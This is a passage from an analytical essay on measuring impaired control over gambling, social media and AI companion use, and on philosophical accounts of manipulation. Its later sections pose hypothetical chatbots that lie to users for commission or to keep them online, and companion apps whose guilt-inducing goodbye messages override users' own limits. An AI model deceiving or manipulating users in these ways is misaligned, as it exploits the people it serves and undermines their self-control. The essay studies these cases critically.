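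Molander and colleagues suggest that questionnaires try to catch as many possible cases as they can, while interviews aim for certainty. The wording of this sign may also contribute to the difference, since someone filling in a form may count a vague wish to gamble less as a failed attempt, whereas an interviewer can ask what he tried and when. A single pop-up question in an app would probably overcount failures for the same reason.

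The number of signs people met in the interview correlated at 0.80 and 0.75 with two other gambling measures, and at 0.45 with depression. The much lower correlation with depression is the right pattern for a measure of gambling problems. But that correlation was only 0.10 among recreational gamblers and 0.60 among people seeking help. Some correlation is expected, since gambling problems may well cause depression. All these figures are for the total number of signs, so they do not show whether failed control in particular is distinct from low mood.

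The Problem Gambling Severity Index, a popular survey questionnaire, has nine questions about the past year, which are listed in *A comparison of university student and community gamblers*. People answer each from 0 for "never" to 3 for "almost always", and a total of 8 or more out of 27 classifies someone as a problem gambler. The questions closest to impaired control are whether the person has bet more than they could afford to lose and whether they have gone back another day to win money back. Neither mentions a limit. A retired man who goes over his £20 budget every week, without harm or guilt, can score 0, and a gambler who has never set a budget can score 27.

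This is partly a result of how the index was made. According to *Disordered gambling or dependence and consequences*, its developers started with 46 questions about dependence, consequences and involvement, and kept nine that clustered closely together. Most of the nine seem to be about consequences. Researchers still disagree about whether the index measures one thing or several.

The Gambling Disorder Test is shorter still, with four questions that follow the ICD-11 diagnosis. Three ask how often in the past year people showed each of the disorder's core features (impaired control, increasing priority and continuation despite harm), and the fourth asks how often gambling caused them significant problems. Each answer scores from 1 for "never" to 5 for "very often". To count as disordered, a gambler must answer "often" or "very often" to all four. A single factor (a statistical summary of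 what the answers have in common) explained about 93% of the variance in a sample of 1,028 people.

### Can control be separated from severity?

The Gambling Disorder Test leaves almost nothing with which to separate them. In a model with one factor, squaring a question's loading, which is its correlation with the factor, gives the share of its variance that the factor explains. The control question has a loading of 0.982, the highest of the four:

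0.982² ≈ 0.964

Only about 3.6% of the variance in answers to the control question is specific to that question, and that includes random error. The correlation that the model implies between two questions is the product of their loadings, which for control and priority is 0.982 × 0.968, or about 0.95. Researchers who want to study control on its own would learn little from the control question that they could not predict from the other three.

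A correlation between impaired control and severity does not make them the same thing. Asking four similar questions in a row, with the same answer choices, tends to raise correlations. People without gambling problems are also likely to answer "never" to all of them. To separate the two, a study would need enough people who have one without the other, such as a wealthy woman who overshoots her budget every week without harm, or a man whose one carefully planned bet ruins him.

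Hodgins (2013), in *Reliability and validity of the Sheehan disability scale modified for pathological gambling*, provides some evidence that control over gambling and the disruption it causes can vary separately. In a relapse-prevention trial, gamblers rated their control from 0 to 10 and how much gambling had disrupted their work, social life and family life. Control and disruption correlated at −0.58 after six months and −0.43 after twelve, so they shared about 34% and 18% of their variance, far less than in the Gambling Disorder Test. Some of the remaining variance may be real information about control, but some must be random error, since people gave only one rating of control each time. Everyone in the trial also had a diagnosis of pathological gambling when it began, and leaving out people without problems tends to lower correlations.

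Schellinck and colleagues separate impaired control from severity. They define problem gambling as continuing to gamble despite negative consequences, and they treat impaired control as a risk factor that comes before it. The two scores still correlate, but a researcher can see which one changes. This matters for the impaired-control test because a new version of a product could raise a total severity score by making people poorer or unhappier, without causing them to break more limits.

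### Measures taken from behaviour

Measuring behaviour avoids some of the problems with questionnaires. The experiment in *Behavioral Impaired Control over Alcohol* gave 210 drinkers 90 minutes of free drinking in small groups and recorded how much they ordered and how high their blood alcohol rose. It adapted an earlier study in which researchers told visitors to a local bar to have no more than three drinks in three hours. Visitors who drank too much and then did badly on mental tests risked losing part of their payment.

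Counting drinks is more objective than asking people about their control, but in the bar study the researchers set the limit. A participant who decides that a fourth drink is worth the risk of losing a few dollars has broken the researchers' rule without breaking a resolution of his own. Asking participants beforehand how much they planned to drink would solve this.

Online gambling accounts can record limits that players set for themselves. If a player sets a deposit limit of £50 a week and the site enforces it, he cannot exceed it there, so the log can contain only indirect signs of impaired control, such as attempts to deposit more or requests to raise the limit. The most telling sign would be the pattern described earlier, in which he repeatedly raises the limit at night and restores it in the morning. A limit that only triggers a reminder is more useful to researchers, because the player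 can exceed it and the log will record that he did. The same applies to time limits.

Cancelled withdrawals are another possible sign of impaired control. A player asks the site to pay out £200, then cancels the request while it is pending and bets the money. The log shows when he made the decision and when he reversed it. He may have had a good reason, though, such as a bet he had already planned to place on Saturday. The number of cancellations also depends on how quickly a site pays. A site that pays at once will record none, however little control its customers have, so comparing sites on this measure alone would be misleading.

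Researchers can also compare what people say they spent with what their accounts show, but this tests memory and honesty more than control. Dickerson cites an experiment in which only two thirds of university students correctly worked out the net loss from a gambling session. Hodgins is more confident about interviews that ask how much time and money people spent, and in his trial other people confirmed the gamblers' reports. A player who thinks he lost £100 but really lost £300 has still kept to his limit if he had allowed himself £400, so the comparison measures control only if he says in advance what he intends to spend.

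All these records miss what people do elsewhere. A player who reaches his limit on one site may open an account with a competitor, and the first site's records will still show that he kept to his limit.

Records without a stated intention are even harder to interpret. Dickerson reviewed the research on whether casino staff could identify problem gamblers by watching them, and concluded that they could not. Regular players with and without problems behave in the same ways, only with different frequencies. He proposed that players set a budget for time and money on a smart card before they start, away from the machines. That would record what they intended, though a player who has to enter a limit may enter a very high one just to get started.

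### People who set no limit

People who never set limits are a problem for nearly all these measures. *Profiles of impulsivity and alcohol use* scores "not applicable" on the Impaired Control Scale as 0, the same as "never". A drinker who gives that answer because she has never tried to limit herself therefore gets the same score on failed control as one who always keeps to her limits. On FLAGS-EGM, a player who never decides how much to spend can truthfully deny spending more than he intended. Account data can't show him breaking a limit, because he never set one.

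The same problem affects a survey of regular video lottery players in Nova Scotia that Dickerson describes. It found that 44% of problem players both set a budget for a session and exceeded it, compared with 21% of other regular players. The remaining players in each group include both those who kept their budgets and those who set none, so these figures do not show how often players who set a budget exceeded it. Among problem players, that rate would be 44% if all of them set a budget, but 88% if only half did. The survey also used having spent more time or money than one should as one of its criteria for identifying problem players, so part of the difference between the groups results from how they were defined.

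A product that keeps people from thinking about limits could look safe. Imagine an app with 1,000 users, of whom 500 set a time limit and 200 break it. After the company hides the clock, only 200 users set a limit and 100 break it. The share of all users who break a limit has fallen from 20% to 10%, but the share among those who set one has risen from 40% to 50%.

Reporting only the second pair of figures is not enough either, because people who still set limits after the change may differ from those who stopped. Those who still set limits might be the most careful users or the ones with the worst problems. A researcher should report how many people set a limit, how many of those kept it, and how many set none. Asking everyone for a plan before each session would leave fewer people out, but it may prompt some to set a limit they would not otherwise have set.

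### What a screening test would find

As the calculation for the DSM-5 criteria showed, false alarms can outnumber true cases when a condition is rare. Suppose a company screens 10,000 users, of whom 2% have impaired control. The test catches 90% of the true cases (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of everyone else (its specificity).

| | Impaired | Not impaired | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
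| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 people it flags, about 27%, are impaired. If the company told each of them that they had lost control, it would be wrong nearly three times out of four. Real questionnaires can also wrongly flag many people. Molander and colleagues cite a community study of 353 people in which the South Oaks Gambling Screen, an older questionnaire, produced 195 false positives when researchers checked it against the structured interview.

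The result depends on whom the company screens. Dickerson gives Australian rates of problem gambling of 2% among all adults, 4.67% among people who play gaming machines and 22.59% among those who play them regularly. If impaired control were as common as problem gambling in each group, 27%, 47% and 84% of the people flagged by the same test would have it. Screening only the heaviest users would therefore reduce the proportion of flagged people who are false alarms, but it would miss light users who cannot keep their limits.

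False alarms matter less for judging a product than for judging a person, because a researcher who knows the error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

In the example this is (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), which recovers the true rate of 2%. If a second version of the product doubled the true rate to 4%, the test would flag 8.4% of its users instead of 6.7%. Because this increase is only about a quarter, a study would need many users to detect it reliably.

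The correction also assumes that the error rates are the same for both versions. Suppose the second version leaves people's control unchanged but makes them unhappier, and unhappy people are more likely to say they have lost control. If this raises the false positive rate from 5% to 7%, the test will flag about 8.7% of users. A researcher who still assumed 5% would wrongly conclude that impaired control had more than doubled.

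## The dispute over behavioural addiction

Many questionnaires about people's control over their social media use are designed to detect addiction, but researchers disagree about whether social media addiction exists. ICD-11 recognizes gambling disorder and gaming disorder, but it is much less settled whether anyone can be addicted to Instagram, work or a chatbot. The impaired-control test takes its central idea from this research, so its defenders need to know which parts of the test would still hold if the critics of behavioural addiction are right.

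### The case for the category

In 2005 the psychologist Mark Griffiths adapted an earlier model of addiction and argued that every addiction, with or without a drug, has the same six components. Fournier, Schimmenti and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing the components model of addiction*, list them:

- **Salience:** the activity dominates the person's thoughts, feelings and behaviour.
- **Tolerance:** the person needs more of it to get the same experience.
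- **Mood modification:** the person does it to change how they feel.
- **Relapse:** the person goes back to it after trying to cut down or stop.
- **Withdrawal:** stopping makes the person feel bad.
- **Conflict:** it causes trouble with other people or within the person.

None of the six components of addiction is specific to drugs, so researchers can look for them in any activity. The Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, the most cited questionnaire of its kind, has one question for each. The relapse question measures failed control by asking how often in the past year people have tried to cut down without success, and it makes up a sixth of the total score.

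Gambling is the strongest case for the category. DSM-5 moved it into the chapter on substance addictions because of their similarities, and Vansteene and colleagues found that the factors associated with gambling problems mostly have the same direction of association in other conditions. For less established cases, *Natural course of behavioral addictions* names reduced control as a key reason for regarding several excessive behaviours as addictions. But Vansteene and colleagues concede that the field lacks good follow-up data on whether these problems last and how much they impair people. They cite a five-year study in which excessive involvement was often temporary. That doesn't rule out addiction, since many people also grow out of drug addictions.

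Matthias Brand and colleagues have proposed stricter conditions for admitting further disorders to the ICD-11 category. Studies must show that the behaviour causes clinically relevant impairment, theories of addiction must explain it better than other theories do, and evidence must show that it involves the psychological mechanisms known from other addictions. Brand and colleagues thought that problematic use of social networks might qualify. These conditions are much harder to meet than a high score on six questions. They also make it possible, at least in principle, to conclude that something other than addiction better explains the behaviour.

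*Craving as a transdiagnostic marker of addiction?* (Allache, Auriacombe and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a single feature, craving, may mark all addictions. It defines craving as an intense, persistent but involuntary desire for a particular substance or activity. DSM-5 made craving one of eleven criteria for substance use disorders. In statistical analyses, it was the easiest of the eleven to meet and the best at distinguishing milder from more severe problems.

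There is less evidence about craving for behaviours than for substances, but some of it is similar. Cues can set off craving in gamblers, gamers and social media users. When researchers questioned people by phone several times a day, people were more likely to gamble or watch pornography in the few hours after their craving rose. Neither DSM-5 nor ICD-11 yet lists craving as a criterion for a behavioural addiction.

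Allache and colleagues hope that craving will capture loss of control, though they say this needs more data. They accept that craving is not pathological in itself, because people crave food when they fast and company when they are isolated. They therefore reserve the term for a desire that is unwanted, outlasts deprivation and takes priority over other rewards. Such a desire is already close to impaired control, so this definition partly assumes what craving was supposed to reveal. Even if craving does mark addiction, it can't replace a question about limits, because people can crave something and still keep their limits.

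### The case against

Joël Billieux and colleagues argued in 2015 that researchers were turning everyday life into pathology. *Methodological issues in behavioral addictions' research* (Loscalzo and Giannini, 2025) sets out the three steps by which, on this view, researchers usually arrive at a new addiction. First, they hear that some people do something a great deal and assume it is an addiction. Next, they write a questionnaire by adapting the symptoms of substance addiction. Then they look for the risk factors that go with substance addiction and inevitably find them, because the questionnaire was based on its symptoms. They never test the original assumption. The literature now has proposed addictions to tanning, tango, fortune-telling and milk tea, as well as dependence on AI chatbots.

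A related objection is that the symptoms of drug addiction change meaning when applied to behaviour. With a drug, tolerance means that the same dose has less effect. In one proposal for internet addiction, wanting better computer equipment counted as tolerance. In an exercise questionnaire, training for longer also counts as tolerance, though a healthy runner does the same before a marathon. Withdrawal from a drug occurs as the drug leaves the body, whereas a gamer who gets irritable when he has to stop may just dislike being interrupted. A questionnaire item on relapse into overwork is whether the person has ignored others who told him to work less, which is a limit set by someone else.

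The objection also applies to the question that matters most for the impaired-control test, which is whether people do something for longer than they intended. Young's Internet Addiction Test asks this about time online, and van Rooij and Prause (2014), in *A critical review of “Internet addiction” criteria with suggestions for the future*, list the item under tolerance. A work addiction questionnaire has a similar item, also meant to measure tolerance. Loscalzo and Giannini think people may say yes to it because they are absorbed in their work, which is surely true of some. A historian who expects to spend an hour in an archive but stays until closing time has stayed longer than she intended, just as the man with the companion app has.

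The man had resolved to leave after an hour, whereas the historian had only estimated that she would stay that long and had no wish to leave then. Both would answer yes to a question about staying "longer than intended". It would be better to ask whether the person had decided to stop by a certain time. A log of planned and actual times is likewise useful only if the plan was such a decision.

Kardefelt-Winther and colleagues (2017), in *How can we conceptualize behavioural addiction without pathologizing common behaviours?*, tried to fix the problem with a stricter definition. As *Psychometric properties of the Maladaptive Daydreaming Scale* summarizes this approach, the behaviour must cause serious impairment or distress, and it must persist. Researchers should not call it an addiction if:

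1. an underlying disorder explains it;
2. it results from a wilful choice;
3. it takes up a lot of time and attention but causes no impairment or distress; or
4. it is a way of coping.

The third exclusion protects the railway enthusiast and seems clearly right. The others are more doubtful. Griffiths (2017) replied with a paper titled *Behavioural addiction and substance addiction should be defined by their similarities not their dissimilarities*. The comparison with substances supports him at least on coping. Many people who depend on alcohol drink to cope, and many are also depressed, but nobody concludes from this that they aren't dependent. If psychiatrists applied the first and fourth exclusions to drinking, they would exclude some of the clearest cases of alcohol dependence. The second is hard to apply because the dispute is partly about how much choice an addicted person has.

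The exclusions matter less for judging a product. If the man with the app uses it to cope with loneliness, Kardefelt-Winther and colleagues would not call him addicted, but the app's goodbye messages could still make him break his limit more often.

### Testing the questionnaires

Satchell, Fido and colleagues (2021), in *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)*, applied the usual method to an activity that nobody regards as a disease. They reworded the statements in four published scales about Facebook and social media to be about spending time with friends in person. They gave the resulting 37 statements to 807 people recruited through British universities.

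The new scale worked by ordinary standards. A group of 313 participants answered again four weeks later, and their two sets of scores correlated at between 0.72 and 0.86. People who spent more time with friends scored higher, and the correlations with personality and risk-taking made sense. Satchell and colleagues then applied a scoring rule from the social media literature, which classified 69% of the participants as addicted to their friends.

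The rule counts a symptom as present if someone answers 3 or more on a five-point scale, and here 3 meant "neither agree nor disagree". Participants counted as addicted if they gave such answers to at least 19 of the 37 statements. When Satchell and colleagues required all 37, the number who counted as addicted fell from 558 to 5. More than half of the statements were about things like thinking of friends and wanting to see them, so someone could reach 19 without reporting that friendship had disrupted their life. On average, participants disagreed with the statements about disruption.

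The study is a satire, but it shows that stable scores and plausible correlations, which are much of the usual evidence for addiction questionnaires, are not enough to validate one. It can't show that nobody is addicted to social media, because a condition can exist even if a questionnaire measures it badly.

Fournier and colleagues examined whether the six components belong together. They randomly split the Bergen scale answers of 4,256 people in Italy into two halves, looked for groupings in one half and tested them on the other. A model in which all six answers reflect one underlying factor fitted badly, with an RMSEA (a measure of error) of 0.137, when they accepted values up to 0.080. A model with salience and tolerance on one factor and the other four components on a second had an RMSEA of 0.073.

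Fournier and colleagues then compared both factors with questionnaires on depression, anxiety and other symptoms. The factor that includes relapse was linked to twelve symptom scores, while salience and tolerance were linked to none. But the analysis estimates each link while holding everything else constant, including the other factor, so this shows only that salience and tolerance add no information about symptoms once the other four components are known. People who think about social media all day may still be more depressed on average. One of the other four components was also more likely to be linked to symptoms because its question is about using social media to forget personal problems.

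Amendola disputed the two factors in a commentary. Fournier, Schimmenti and Musetti replied in *Further evidence for the bidimensionality of the components model of addiction* that the two factors hold up across several datasets. Amendola ran a further analysis in *A reply to “Further evidence for the bidimensionality of the components model of addiction”*, again found one factor, and repeated that a scale with one question per component is a weak basis for rejecting a model. That last point seems fair, and it applies equally to using such a scale to support the model.

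*Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use* (Ciudad-Fernández, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) found the same division among 2,761 adolescents in Spain, on both the Bergen scale and the nine-question Social Media Disorder Scale. Among adolescents with similar scores on the other components, those who scored higher on salience and tolerance were less depressed, less lonely and more satisfied with their lives. The paper recommends replacing both scales with instruments that assess impaired control and impairment in daily life.

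Maurage, Billieux and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far in *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior*. They reanalysed answers to the Social Media Disorder Scale from a 2017 international survey of 190,335 students in 40 countries, whose average age was 13.6. In most regions, separating salience and tolerance from the rest again gave a better fit. Overall, though, the error was only slightly lower with two factors (0.036) than with one (0.038), and both values indicate a good fit.

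Salience and tolerance had almost no association with psychological problems, sleep or life satisfaction, and the other factor was only weakly associated with them. The study therefore gives a reason to drop salience and tolerance from the score, but it also suggests that the remaining questions reveal little about how a thirteen-year-old is doing. Only 23% of the model's parameters were equivalent across regions, so a higher average in one country may reflect how students there understood the questions.

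Billieux is an author of all three studies, so results from other researchers are especially useful. Loscalzo and Giannini cite work on Instagram by Marengo and colleagues that found the same two groups of components. But according to *Network modeling of problematic social media use components*, some earlier studies found that tolerance, along with relapse, was among the components most closely connected to the rest.

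An analysis of the Social Media Disorder Scale that Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues mention is more awkward for the impaired-control test. It grouped failed attempts to cut down with salience, tolerance and withdrawal, as signs of heavy involvement, and put negative consequences on a separate factor. This could easily happen because heavy users have more reason to try to cut down and more chances to fail. Failed control may therefore partly measure involvement too. To show otherwise, a researcher should compare people who use a product for the same amount of time.

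### What calling it an addiction does

Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood (2025) compared how many Instagram users think they are addicted with how many have symptoms of addiction. Nautilus' *You May Not Need to Slow Your Scroll* describes their first study, of 380 American adults who used Instagram at least once a month and who resembled the wider population. SocPortal's *Instagram users overestimate their "addiction" to the social network, study reveals* reports that 18% (about 68 people) agreed that they were addicted, including 5% who agreed strongly, but only 2% (about 8 people) showed symptoms.

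Some of this gap may arise because people use "addicted" loosely, as when they say they are addicted to crosswords. The 2% also depends on the symptom questions and on where the researchers set the cutoff, and Satchell and colleagues showed how much a cutoff can matter. Still, a ninefold difference is a good reason not to treat people's statements that they are addicted as a measure of addiction.

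Anderson and Wood think that most excessive social media use is habit, and that the news encourages people to mistake it for addiction. They counted 4,383 articles about social media "addiction" and 50 about social media "habits". In their second study, of 824 users, framing Instagram use as an addiction was associated with a weaker sense of control over it and more blame for both the user and the app, as Scimex's *You're probably less addicted to Instagram than you think* reports.

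If the label lowers people's sense of control, self-reports can change while behaviour stays the same. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's users say in spring that they can't control their use, and 15% say so in autumn, after a summer of news stories about AI addiction. The product may not have changed, and users may be keeping their limits as well as ever. A questionnaire with "addiction" in its title might have the same effect. Self-reports can also err in the opposite direction, as with the Swedish gamblers, who felt in control while they were losing it.

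Assigning users at random to two versions of a product removes much of this problem, because both groups read the same news. It doesn't help if one version uses the label. A pop-up warning people that they may be addicted could help more of them stop on time while making them feel less in control. A questionnaire would miss that improvement, but records of users' limits and actual use would show it. The label could still affect those records, because people who believe they are addicted may set stricter limits, which are easier to break.

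### Measuring impaired control without a disorder

Suppose there is no such disorder as social media addiction or chatbot addiction. Could researchers still use impaired control as a single measured symptom?

The most radical reason for doubt comes from the philosopher Jeremy Pober, who questions whether even drug addiction is a single kind of thing. In *Addiction is Not a Natural Kind* (2013), he defines a natural kind as a category that supports scientific predictions because its members share a cluster of properties produced by a common mechanism. Human and squid eyes, for example, both have a retina and a pupil, and both detect movement, but they evolved separately, so a new discovery about human eyes is a poor guide to what biologists will find in squid.

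Pober thinks that addictions to different drugs are related in the same loose way. He considers three proposed mechanisms. According to one theory, drug use becomes a habit as control of behaviour shifts to the dorsal striatum, a part of the brain, but cannabis addiction doesn't seem to involve the dopamine activity that the theory predicts there. Berridge and Robinson's sensitization theory implies that addicted people come to want their drug at the expense of other rewards, but cannabis addiction seems to make people want other rewards more. The third theory attributes addiction to weakened control by the front of the brain, but the changes there differ between stimulants and opiates. Pober concludes that scientists should study addiction to particular substances, or groups of substances, instead of addiction in general.

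Pober deliberately left out gambling to judge the category by its clearest cases. If those cases share no mechanism, adding gambling and chatbots won't give the category one. He also rejects loss of control as the common feature, calling it "far too heterogeneous" to count as a single property.

Allache and colleagues would reply that craving may be the common core, and they cite evidence that similar brain networks predict craving across different addictions. Pober treats his conclusion as a working hypothesis, so findings like these could overturn it. But the findings are still preliminary, and it would be unwise to rest the impaired-control test on them.

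A better reply is that people can measure something without assuming that it always has the same cause. An employer can count late arrivals even if one employee oversleeps and another relies on a bad bus service. Researchers can likewise count broken limits without making a diagnosis. Strictly speaking, impaired control would then be a pattern of behaviour and not a symptom, because a symptom implies an underlying condition.

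Van Rooij and Prause also recommend that research on internet use study problem behaviours rather than the supposed disease. It also helps that rival questionnaires overlap on impaired control. *How much online pornography is too much?* compared two scales built on different theories and found them largely independent, except for a link between impaired control on one and relapse on the other.

Van Rooij and Prause object to relying on control because people who report losing it may still be acting voluntarily. They would want evidence that someone could not stop even when a valued alternative was available. That is a reasonable demand if the claim is that users are unable to stop, but the impaired-control test, as defined here, requires only that they repeatedly fail to stop.

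Pober's argument still restricts what researchers can do with the count of broken limits. If gamblers and chatbot users break their limits for different reasons, findings about gamblers may not carry over. Researchers would have to check again, with chatbot users, whether a questionnaire about control works, which design features weaken control, and how many broken limits should cause concern. They would also have to separately measure any harm a companion app does to its users, because the ruined finances of people with gambling disorder would not be evidence of it.

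## What manipulation is, and whether loss of control shows it

Suppose a researcher has counted how often users of a companion app break the limits they set on their own use, and has shown that the app's goodbye messages cause some of these failures. That doesn't yet show that the app manipulates anyone, because plenty of innocent things make people break their limits. Whether the app manipulates its users depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that.

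Philosophers agree more about examples of manipulation than about its definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a man whose arguments have failed to change a woman's mind. He might exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, make her feel guilty, nag her, sulk, or make her doubt her own judgment. Exaggeration looks like trickery and nagging looks like pressure, and it is hard to say what the two have in common. Shlomo Cohen thinks that no exact definition is possible and that influences only resemble the clear cases more or less closely. If he is right, the criterion reading of the impaired-control test fails, because it offers an exact definition. The evidence reading could survive, because manipulation can have signs even if it has no sharp boundaries.

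### A lie, a slot machine and a thriller

A man asks a chatbot where to put his savings. The chatbot's company earns a commission on one fund, so it has set up the chatbot to claim falsely that the government guarantees that fund. He moves his money into the fund that afternoon and never opens the app again. This lie is manipulation on nearly every account, but the man hasn't broken any limit, because he never set one. Influence can therefore be manipulative without causing impaired control, so the criterion reading is false as it stands.

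The test would miss some manipulation even if its defenders narrowed the claim to manipulation of how long or how often people use a product. A single lie can manipulate someone into staying, as when a chatbot falsely tells a father that his daughter will be online in ten minutes, but impaired control requires repeated failures of control.

It is harder to say whether causing impaired control is sufficient for manipulation. A slot machine could carry a large, truthful sign: "We designed this machine to keep you playing longer than you planned. On average, you will lose 8% of every bet." Regular players might read the sign and still go over their budgets. Similarly, a series of thrillers that ends every chapter on a cliffhanger can keep a reader up past her bedtime. Whether the slot machine or the thrillers manipulate people depends on the account of manipulation.

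### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulating someone as intentionally and covertly influencing their decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting them. The weaknesses include biases that most people share, such as following the crowd, and personal vulnerabilities, such as a particular fear. Lying is one way to influence someone covertly.

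By this definition, the slot machine with the sign does not manipulate its players, so causing impaired control is not sufficient for manipulation. Susser and colleagues argue that people who know about an influence can take it into account when they decide. They suspect that what looks like open manipulation is usually a failed attempt at hidden manipulation. But the players know exactly what the machine is for and still go over their budgets, so knowing about an influence does not always enable people to resist it.

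Broken limits are also weak evidence of hidden influence, because people break limits under open influences too. An experiment could provide stronger evidence. Just before the goodbye message, a companion app could tell some users that the company had tested several messages and kept the one that held people longest. This notice would also remind users that they were about to leave, so another group should get a plain reminder instead. If the informed group kept its limits much better than the reminded group, the message probably worked partly because users didn't understand it.

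Susser and colleagues discuss a similar real case, in which the Uber app reminds drivers who try to log out how close they are to an earnings goal. They don't conclude that every such practice is manipulative, since many people probably understand what they are facing. By the tenth night, the man with the companion app surely expects the goodbye message too, but he may still not know that the company chose it because it works on people who feel guilty about leaving. The definition doesn't settle how much he has to understand before the influence stops being hidden.

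A common objection to the whole account is that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are manipulative but easy to notice. For example, an AI companion that tells a user it will be lonely without him is openly guilt-tripping him.

### Leading people astray

Robert Noggle argued in *Manipulative Actions* (1996) that manipulators adjust a person's "psychological levers" of belief, desire and emotion. Ideally, beliefs are true and relevant, desires fit the person's reasons, and emotions suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these ideals as the manipulator sees them. On this account, a preacher who believes in hell and frightens his congregation with it is not manipulating them, but an atheist who gives the same sermon to raise money is manipulating them.

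Noggle counts tempting as a form of manipulation, so influence can be manipulative even when it is disclosed. If a slot machine designer thinks players have no good reason to want another spin, and builds the machine to make them want one, she manipulates them even if a sign discloses this. A novelist who thinks her ending is worth a late night does not manipulate her readers. Both products lead people to exceed limits they set for themselves, but they differ in whether the maker thinks people have good reason for the desire she creates. Users' failure to keep their limits is evidence of what the maker thinks only if she knows about it and carries on.

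This account did not easily cover pressure, because someone who gives in to nagging may have no false belief or misplaced emotion. In his later book, *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle argues that all manipulation works by inducing mistakes, and that pressure induces akrasia, which means acting against one's own judgment of what is best. A man makes this kind of mistake if he lends his brother money just to stop the nagging, even though he thinks he shouldn't.

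Noggle's account comes closest of the main accounts to the impaired-control test, because it treats failures of self-control as the mechanism behind a whole class of manipulation. But a single akratic choice is enough for manipulation on his account, whereas impaired control is a pattern. People can also break their limits without akrasia. If temptation works by changing people's judgment, as Holton argues, then the man with the app does what he thinks best at half past ten. Noggle could reply that the app has then given the man a faulty belief, which is also a mistake.

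According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it remains to be seen whether the claim about akrasia will convince people, and Cohen has already questioned it. Giving in to manipulation can be sensible, which is one reason to doubt the claim. If a woman's friend will sulk for a week unless she lends him her car for an hour, lending it may be her best option, and she may know it. He has manipulated her, but she hasn't acted against her judgment.

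Michael Cholbi makes the related suggestion that manipulation can wear down people's resistance until they form intentions that don't reflect their considered values. This would explain why a fifth goodbye message might work when the first did not. His suggestion relies on the idea that self-control runs down with use, which psychologists dispute.

### Indifference to good reasons

Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, treats manipulation as a kind of negligence. A manipulator chooses a way of influencing someone because it is effective, not because it shows the person good reasons. He need not wish anyone harm. Klenk compares this to Frankfurt's idea of bullshit. Unlike a liar, who wants people to believe something false, a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true.

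The description fits a lot of engagement design. Suppose a company tries forty goodbye messages and keeps whichever one adds the most minutes of use. If nobody asks whether the message gives users a good reason to stay, the company is negligent in Klenk's sense, even if the winning message turns out to be a useful reminder to save one's work. The slot machine is manipulative too if its designer chose the lights and sounds only because they work. The thriller is less clear. A novelist may add a cliffhanger just because it keeps people reading, but thriller readers want suspense, so the cliffhanger also gives them a reason to go on.

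Causing impaired control is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. A company may negligently choose a message that everyone ignores, so no one exceeds their limits. Many people may also exceed their limits after an honest notice, such as one saying that a user's sister has replied. Exceeded limits are still some evidence of manipulation, because a company that chooses messages only by how many minutes of use they produce is likely to end up with ones that override people's plans. The company's records of how it chose its messages would be better evidence, and an auditor could read them without surveying users.

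Klenk also separates acting manipulatively from being manipulated. He defines manipulated behaviour as behaviour explained by an injustice. Othello kills his wife because Iago has tricked him into believing that she is unfaithful. If he had got the same false belief from a bad dream, nobody would have manipulated him. On this view, technology can manipulate people without having any intentions. But impaired control is not enough to show manipulation, because a researcher who knows that a design led people to break their limits would still have to show that it did so unjustly.

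### Four axes for AI systems

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Micah Carroll and colleagues consider systems that might manipulate people without their designers intending it. Besides incentives, they characterize manipulation by intent, covertness and harm. A system has intent if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, rather than finding the behaviour by chance. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. For harm, they cite a proposal that an action harms someone who would have been better off overall without it.

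Carroll and colleagues do not combine the axes into a single definition, and they find problems with each. Researchers have no agreed way to measure intent. To say that a news feed has harmed someone, one has to decide what they would have been like without it and which changes were for the worse.

Impaired control is most useful for judging harm, because users who set limits supply their own standard. Carroll and colleagues similarly propose that Meta ask people how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month and have its recommender systems take the answer into account. They warn that platforms have a conflict of interest over some of these preferences, and that respecting other preferences might be unethical. Exceeding a limit is also only a possible harm, since staying longer than planned may benefit the user.

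They also point out that a recommender system cannot make anyone addicted in a single step, but a capable system that optimizes over many steps could shift a user gradually. Watching users for one evening would probably miss this.

They think manipulation probably has to be covert. If people know about an influence and assent to it, it is persuasion, and if they know about it and don't assent, it is coercion. The man with the companion app knows about the goodbye messages and doesn't want them to work on him, so they aren't persuasion. They aren't coercion either, because the cited definition requires that a person have only one acceptable option, and he can close the app. This division leaves no room for open influences that people reject but still give in to, which are the ones the impaired-control test is supposed to catch.

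### The argument for the test

Since these accounts do not make caused impaired control sufficient, a defender of the test needs a separate argument. The most promising one starts from what is wrong with manipulation:

1. Manipulation wrongs people by undermining their self-government.
2. People who repeatedly fail to keep their own limits are failing to govern themselves.
3. So an influence that works by causing such failures is manipulative.

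The conclusion follows only with a further premise, that any influence short of force that works by undermining self-government is manipulation. A careless driver who demolishes a garden wall is not an arsonist, even though arson also wrongs people by destroying their property.

Susser and colleagues think manipulation wrongs people by undermining their self-government. They think it can lead people towards ends they haven't chosen, or make them act for reasons that are not really their own. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply that Klenk co-wrote, objects with the example of an imaginary app called Breakthrough, which reminds users of their goals and prompts them to question social expectations. A user called Cordula drops several old friends, trains for a triathlon, and endorses all of this on reflection. She seems to govern herself, yet the app influences her life so strongly that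 she also seems manipulated.

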